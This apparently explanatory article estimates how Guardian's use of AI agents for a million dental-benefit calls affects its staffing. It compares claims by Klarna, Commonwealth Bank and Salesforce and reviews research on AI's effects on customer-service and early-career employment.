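| Unfilled vacancy | Nobody loses a job, but an applicant never gets one | Falls as people leave | No |
| Reassignment to harder calls | Keeps the job, which changes | Stays the same | No |
| Transfer to a contractor | Keeps the work at first, with a new employer | Falls at once | No |

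Prestileo's remark is compatible with all four possibilities, though it sounds like reassignment. For example, an insurer could lay off two-thirds of a team and have the remaining third focus on the difficult cases.

The research firm Gartner surveyed 275 customer service leaders about staffing. Of these, 45% reported a hiring freeze and 20% reported forced cuts (Gibson, 2026, *AI’s effect on customer service headcount*). 71% were moving people to different roles within customer service, and 39% were moving people to other parts of the business. Only 21% had reduced headcount because of AI, by an average of 16.7% over 18 months. Averaged over all 275 organizations, counting each equally, that is a reduction of about 3.5%.

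The survey relies on managers' own accounts and their judgment of what happened "because of AI", but it suggests that unfilled vacancies and reassignment are much more common than layoffs. Gartner also found that 7% of the leaders had rehired people after earlier reductions and another 11% planned to.

### How much work a million calls is

A rough estimate of the number of jobs involved needs only two assumptions, the length of a call and the hours a person spends on the phones in a year:

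full-time jobs = calls × minutes per call ÷ 60 ÷ phone hours per person

A full-time representative might have 1,600 phone hours a year after vacation, breaks and training. At 10 minutes each, a million calls take 166,667 hours, which is enough work for about 104 full-time representatives.

| Assumed length of a call | Hours a year | Full-time jobs | Jobs left if AI agents resolve 70% of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
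| 5 minutes | 83,333 | 52 | 16 |
| 10 minutes | 166,667 | 104 | 31 |
| 15 minutes | 250,000 | 156 | 47 |

At the $6 per call assumed earlier, Guardian would spend about $58,000 a year on each of the 104 jobs. That seems reasonable for US wages and overhead, so the two sets of invented numbers are at least consistent. The estimate of 104 jobs could be low, because representatives also wait between calls. If they spend only 80% of their phone hours talking or writing notes, the work takes about 130 people.

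The table is not a forecast that Guardian will lay off 73 people. The older automation that Guardian described years ago may already handle some of the million calls, and any calls it handles take up no representative's time now. Representatives also rarely answer only one kind of question. The work of the 104 jobs could be spread across 416 people who each spend a quarter of their time on these calls. Guardian could then fill that time with other calls without eliminating any positions.

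Staff turnover could also reduce the need for layoffs. If 104 people do only this work, 30% of them leave each year, and Guardian replaces none of them, the team would shrink to 73 after one year, 51 after two and 36 after three. That is close to the 31 it needs, without any layoffs. With turnover of 15%, 64 people would still be there after three years. A slow rollout would therefore avoid layoffs that a launch within weeks might require, but Guardian hasn't said how quickly it plans to move calls to Sierra.

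The AI agents will also create a little work. The random comparison described earlier, between AI agents and representatives, requires auditors to check about 13,400 calls. At 15 minutes per call, that would occupy roughly two people for a year.

### The 2,000 people in India

Guardian's largest publicly announced staffing change this year came from a separate deal with HCLTech. On July 16, 2026, HCLTech (2026) announced a seven-year agreement under which it will acquire Guardian India, a center for technology, operations and shared services. Nearly 2,000 employees will move to HCLTech and form a unit that works only for Guardian, led by the center's current head, Karunakaran Azhisur. The price reported in Outlook Business' *HCLTech acquires Guardian India for $10.5 million* is about $5,000 per employee, so both companies presumably care more about the seven years of service than about the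 sale.

HCLTech's announcement doesn't mention dental calls. The agreement covers group benefits, the business that includes employers' dental plans, and "operations" could mean almost anything from processing claims to answering phones, but that doesn't show that the 2,000 used to answer the calls Sierra now takes. Even if representatives in India had answered all of the million calls, which nobody has reported, the work would have occupied about 100 of the 2,000.

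An earlier agreement between the companies seems even less related to answering calls. In January, HCLTech (2026) said the partnership covered developing, supporting and testing applications, and managing infrastructure.

The July deal is a clear case of transfer to a contractor. Guardian's headcount falls by nearly 2,000 without a layoff, and everyone still has work on the first day. HCLTech says the agreement will reduce costs, and it plans to expand the use of its AI Force platform in Guardian's business, but it gives no guarantee in the announcement about how long the jobs will last. Later job losses would be harder to see from outside. HCLTech has more than 223,000 employees, so losing all of these positions would change its total by less than 1%.

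### Klarna, Commonwealth Bank and Salesforce

Guardian's results are not yet available, but three other companies have already claimed that AI took over much of their customer service. Some of these claims hold up much better than others when checked with the same arithmetic as Guardian's million calls.

#### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, launched an AI agent built on OpenAI's models in early 2024. Klarna soon said the agent was doing the work of 700 full-time support staff (Fortune, 2024). By the third quarter of 2025, that figure had risen to 853 and the agent had saved the company $60 million, according to Customer Experience Dive.

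Klarna's total headcount meanwhile fell from about 5,527 in 2022 to 2,907 in 2025. Entrepreneur's *Here's How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half* attributes the fall to a hiring freeze and people leaving on their own, though Customer Experience Dive says Klarna also laid off workers. The fall is mostly separate from the figure of 700, because outside contractors provided much of Klarna's customer service and many of the jobs behind that figure were never included in Klarna's headcount.

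In May 2025, Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person, though it kept its AI agent. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the focus on cost had lowered quality. In February 2026, he said he expected the workforce to drop from 3,000 to below 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs, since about 20% of staff leave each year (Fortune, 2026). At that rate, Klarna would fall below 2,000 in two years if it hired no one, so taking until 2030 implies that it will still replace about half of the people who leave.

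#### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union challenged the cuts at Australia's workplace tribunal, saying that call volumes were rising and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank apologized, said the jobs weren't redundant, and let the 45 people choose whether to stay, move to another role or leave.

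The bank's own figure was reason to doubt that the bot accounted for all 45 job cuts. A reduction of 2,000 calls a week is 104,000 a year. At 10 minutes a call, that is about 11 full-time jobs. Calls would have had to average 42 minutes to account for all 45. The bank may have had other reasons for the cuts, but the bot's effect on calls could explain only about a quarter of them.

#### Salesforce

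Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, said in 2025 that AI agents had allowed the company to reduce its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. He said the agents had handled around 1.5 million customer conversations, about as many as human staff handled in the same period. The reduction of about 4,000 is not the number of people laid off, because the company said it had stopped filling vacancies for support engineers and had moved hundreds of people into other departments, including sales.

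Salesforce also sells the AI agents in question, so it had a reason to make the effect sound large. Dina reports that Salesforce is now buying Fin, which makes AI agents for customer service, for $3.6 billion.

The table shows how much staff time each AI conversation would have to replace for the company's claim to be true, assuming each person works 1,600 hours a year.

| Company | Jobs, or equivalent work, linked to AI | Conversations taken or avoided | Staff time each would have to replace | What happened next |
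|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna | 700 | 2.3 million in the first month | 2.4 minutes | Resumed some hiring in 2025, but expects to keep shrinking |
| Commonwealth Bank | 45 | 2,000 a week | 42 minutes | Restored all 45 jobs within weeks |
| Salesforce | 4,000 | 1.5 million in under a year | More than 4 hours | Is buying another maker of AI agents |

Klarna's claim of equivalent work is easy to believe, since a support worker could plausibly spend two or three minutes on a short chat about a payment. Salesforce's claim needs more explanation, because although some problems with business software take a support engineer half a day, the AI agents presumably handled the simpler ones. Other cost-cutting probably accounts for part of the 4,000.

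Guardian could avoid this kind of doubt by publishing any change in staff numbers together with the number of calls its AI agents resolve. If it announced that a million AI calls had replaced 500 jobs, the calls would have had to average 48 minutes to account for the cuts, and readers would be right to look for another cause.

### What researchers have found

#### AI that assists support staff

Guardian could have chosen software that helps support staff, which is the subject of the best-known study of AI in customer service. *Generative AI at Work* (2023), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, followed 5,179 support staff at a software company that introduced an AI assistant to different groups at different times. The assistant suggested replies during chats with customers, and the staff decided whether to use them. The study compared staff who had the assistant with staff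 who didn't have it yet, and found that it raised the number of problems solved per hour by 14% on average.

Gains varied widely around the average. Novices and less skilled staff solved 34% more problems per hour, while the most experienced gained almost nothing. This is probably because the assistant had learned from the best workers' conversations and spread their methods to everyone else.

A 14% productivity gain would let 91 people do the work of 104. An AI agent that answers 70% of the calls alone could save much more labor, which helps explain why insurers want one. But a representative with a good AI assistant is still on the call to notice that a patient had a crown under another insurer.

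*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a similar spread in a field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, which estimated the effect of AI assistance on five groups of support staff. With the assistance, the first group replied about 12% faster, while the fifth replied about 9% slower and the share of that group's customers who soon contacted Alibaba again rose by 3.5 percentage points. A tool that helps most of an insurer's representatives may therefore not help all of them.

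#### Young workers in exposed jobs

If companies shrink mostly by not hiring, the effect should appear first among early-career job seekers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen looked for it in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), using records from the payroll company ADP. Their sample covers the same set of firms each month from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees. They divided occupations into fifths by how much of the work AI could do.

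Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. In the other three fifths, it grew by about 10%. Employment in the exposed group is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The researchers traced the gap to weaker hiring. Young people in exposed jobs were no more likely than before to leave or lose them. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI mostly to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they use it mostly as a helper. An AI agent that answers a benefits call on its own is clearly the first kind of use.

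Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and some of their results give reason for caution. In one version of the comparison, young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points behind those in the least exposed fifth. The difference shrinks to 9 points after adjusting for how many people in each occupation went to college. After also adjusting for interest rates and remote work, it is 8 points, which is small enough that it could be due to chance. Education might be the real cause, or it might be part of how AI has its effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from books.

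National survey data are more reassuring. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when many look for their first job. This was true compared with earlier summers, and relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included people who wanted a job but had stopped looking.

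Both findings can be true. A graduate who can't find a job in customer support may take one in a warehouse, which lowers employment in the exposed occupation without raising unemployment. Many representatives don't have a college degree, so research on graduates may not apply well to them, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree.

#### Call centers

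The newest figures on call center employment, from Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), put worldwide headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount has fallen year over year in each of the last eight quarters, after no such declines from 2009 until then, and the latest drop was the steepest. The decline began in high-income countries.

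Revelio also tracked what former call center workers did next. Of those who moved to another kind of work, only 10.8% got better jobs in fields that are still growing, such as technical support or software, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

Other reports from this year describe growth in outsourcing. In August, *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (Sellers, 2026) reported that the Philippine outsourcing sector was still expanding. *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg) reported the same for overseas call centers and quoted Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who thinks AI is fueling the industry's expansion.

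The sources may disagree partly because they count different things. Outsourcing includes bookkeeping and programming as well as phone calls, and an overseas call center can grow by taking work from an American one while the worldwide total falls. AI could even help move that work abroad, for instance by making it easier for a new employee there to answer questions about an unfamiliar American plan. But Revelio finds that call centers have stalled or declined in middle-income countries too, so this can't explain all of the disagreement. The fall so far is small compared with what one would expect if AI agents were already taking 70% of calls everywhere.

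### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. They list customer service among the occupations where AI is reducing employment.

The count includes only cuts that a company announced and blamed on AI. It therefore covers only the first of the four effects, and it misses layoffs for which the company gave another reason. It wouldn't include Klarna's shrinkage through attrition or the transfer of Guardian's staff in India. The 208,000 cuts over 42 months average about 5,000 a month. Goldman's own model, which is meant to capture hiring as well, put the net loss in affected industries at about 11,000 a month as of June. In February, Allwork.Space (2026) had reported an estimate of 5,000 to 10,000 a month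 for the previous year.

The count can also be too high, because companies choose the reason they give for job cuts. Investors would rather hear that AI has made a company efficient than that its sales are weak, and a company that sells AI has a further motive to credit it. In July, Commonwealth Bank blamed a voice bot for 45 redundancies, but in August it admitted that the jobs were still needed.

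The monthly figures are the best reason for doubt. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, recorded 38,579 planned cuts attributed to AI in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October. This 97% drop must reflect changes in which companies were cutting jobs and how they explained the cuts, since the amount of work AI can do surely didn't fall that much over the summer. Over the same months, market and economic conditions overtook AI as the most common reason employers gave for this year's cuts.

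A company can also cut jobs to pay for AI before the AI does any of the work. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said in April that whether or not AI was replacing the jobs, the money for those roles was going to AI. AI is then the cause of the cuts in one sense, but the remaining staff have to do the work. Gartner's analysts warn customer service departments about a version of this mistake, in which they cut staff because of what they expect AI to do and rehire them later.

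AI may still be reducing jobs. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, describes an October memo in which Goldman saw the effects spreading beyond technology to finance, telecommunications and administrative services. To find out whether AI agents reduced jobs at an insurer, though, one would want to compare the change in its staffing, including contractors, after it adopted them with the change over the same period at a similar insurer that hadn't.

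Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that among people who lose a job, those aged 35 and older are hit hardest, and that finding a new job takes about five weeks longer. This fits with the payroll study, because a hiring freeze mostly hurts young people who never get in, while a layoff hurts experienced people who have to start again. Whether Guardian freezes hiring or lays people off would partly determine which group is hurt more.

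### The calls that remain

Representatives who stay will probably have a harder job, because the AI agents will take the quick questions first. Suppose the average call takes 10 minutes, and the 70% that the AI agents resolve would have taken a representative 8 minutes each. The remaining calls then average nearly 15 minutes:

(10 − 0.7 × 8) ÷ 0.3 ≈ 14.7

The AI agents would take 70% of the calls but only 56% of the work, so Guardian would need about 46 full-time representatives for the remaining calls instead of the 31 in the table. An insurer that planned its staffing by the number of calls would have a third fewer representatives than it needed. Callers who needed a person would then wait on hold, which Taylor said nobody should have to do.

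The work also changes. Confirming that a patient has $400 left of an annual maximum is dull, but it gives a representative a short rest between difficult conversations. Without such calls, the day consists of disputed limits, missing records from other insurers, and questions from dental offices about wrong quotes. Many callers will have already spent several minutes with an AI agent that couldn't help them. Some representatives will prefer this to reading out percentages all day, and it would be fair to pay them more for it.

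Guardian would also have to change how it judges representatives. A target of 10 minutes per call that was reasonable for a mixture of calls would push representatives to rush the calls that need 15 minutes.

Training may be the most serious difficulty. New representatives learn the plans by answering easy questions, and if AI agents answer those, beginners start with the hard ones. AI assistance could make up for some of this. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that it helped novices most, and that staff with two months' experience who used the assistant performed about as well as staff with six months' experience who didn't. But the assistant in their study learned from skilled people's conversations. An insurer that stops training such people will eventually have fewer good examples for its software.

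One partial remedy would be for Guardian to send a random 5% of calls straight to representatives, which would also let it compare error rates. That would be 50,000 calls a year, or about five full-time jobs. Beginners could practice on the ordinary calls while a supervisor listened. Guardian would also have people who could still answer a plain benefits question if Sierra's service failed or the contract ended.

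### What dental offices gain

Shorter holds would help the dental offices that call Guardian. Guardian hasn't published its hold times, but if callers wait 5 minutes on average and the AI agents remove the whole wait, the offices would save 83,333 hours a year across one million calls, equivalent to 52 full-time jobs. At $30 an hour, that time would be worth $2.5 million, not far below the $3.15 million that Guardian saved in the basic example.

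A single office would hardly notice the time saved. If 50,000 offices shared the calls equally, each would make 20 a year and save 100 minutes in total. No practice will employ fewer receptionists because of that, and some of the time wasn't lost anyway, since staff do other work with the phone on speaker. The benefit would become substantial only if most insurers answered immediately, because each office deals with many of them.

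More immediately, dental office staff could call when it suits them. A receptionist who knows the insurer will pick up can check coverage for a crown and give the patient a price before they leave. If hold times are unpredictable, it makes more sense to save the calls for a quiet hour and phone the patient later. An AI agent could also take calls before the office opens, if Guardian lets it run outside normal hours.

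Dental offices should save time overall even if the answers become somewhat less accurate. When a patient receives a larger bill than the office quoted, someone has to explain it, call the insurer and perhaps arrange a payment plan. If that takes an hour and each faster answer saves 5 minutes, one additional wrong quote in every twelve calls would use up all the time the office gained, but a rise in errors of that size seems unlikely. Patients might be worse off, because they get little of the saved time and usually pay the difference on the bill.
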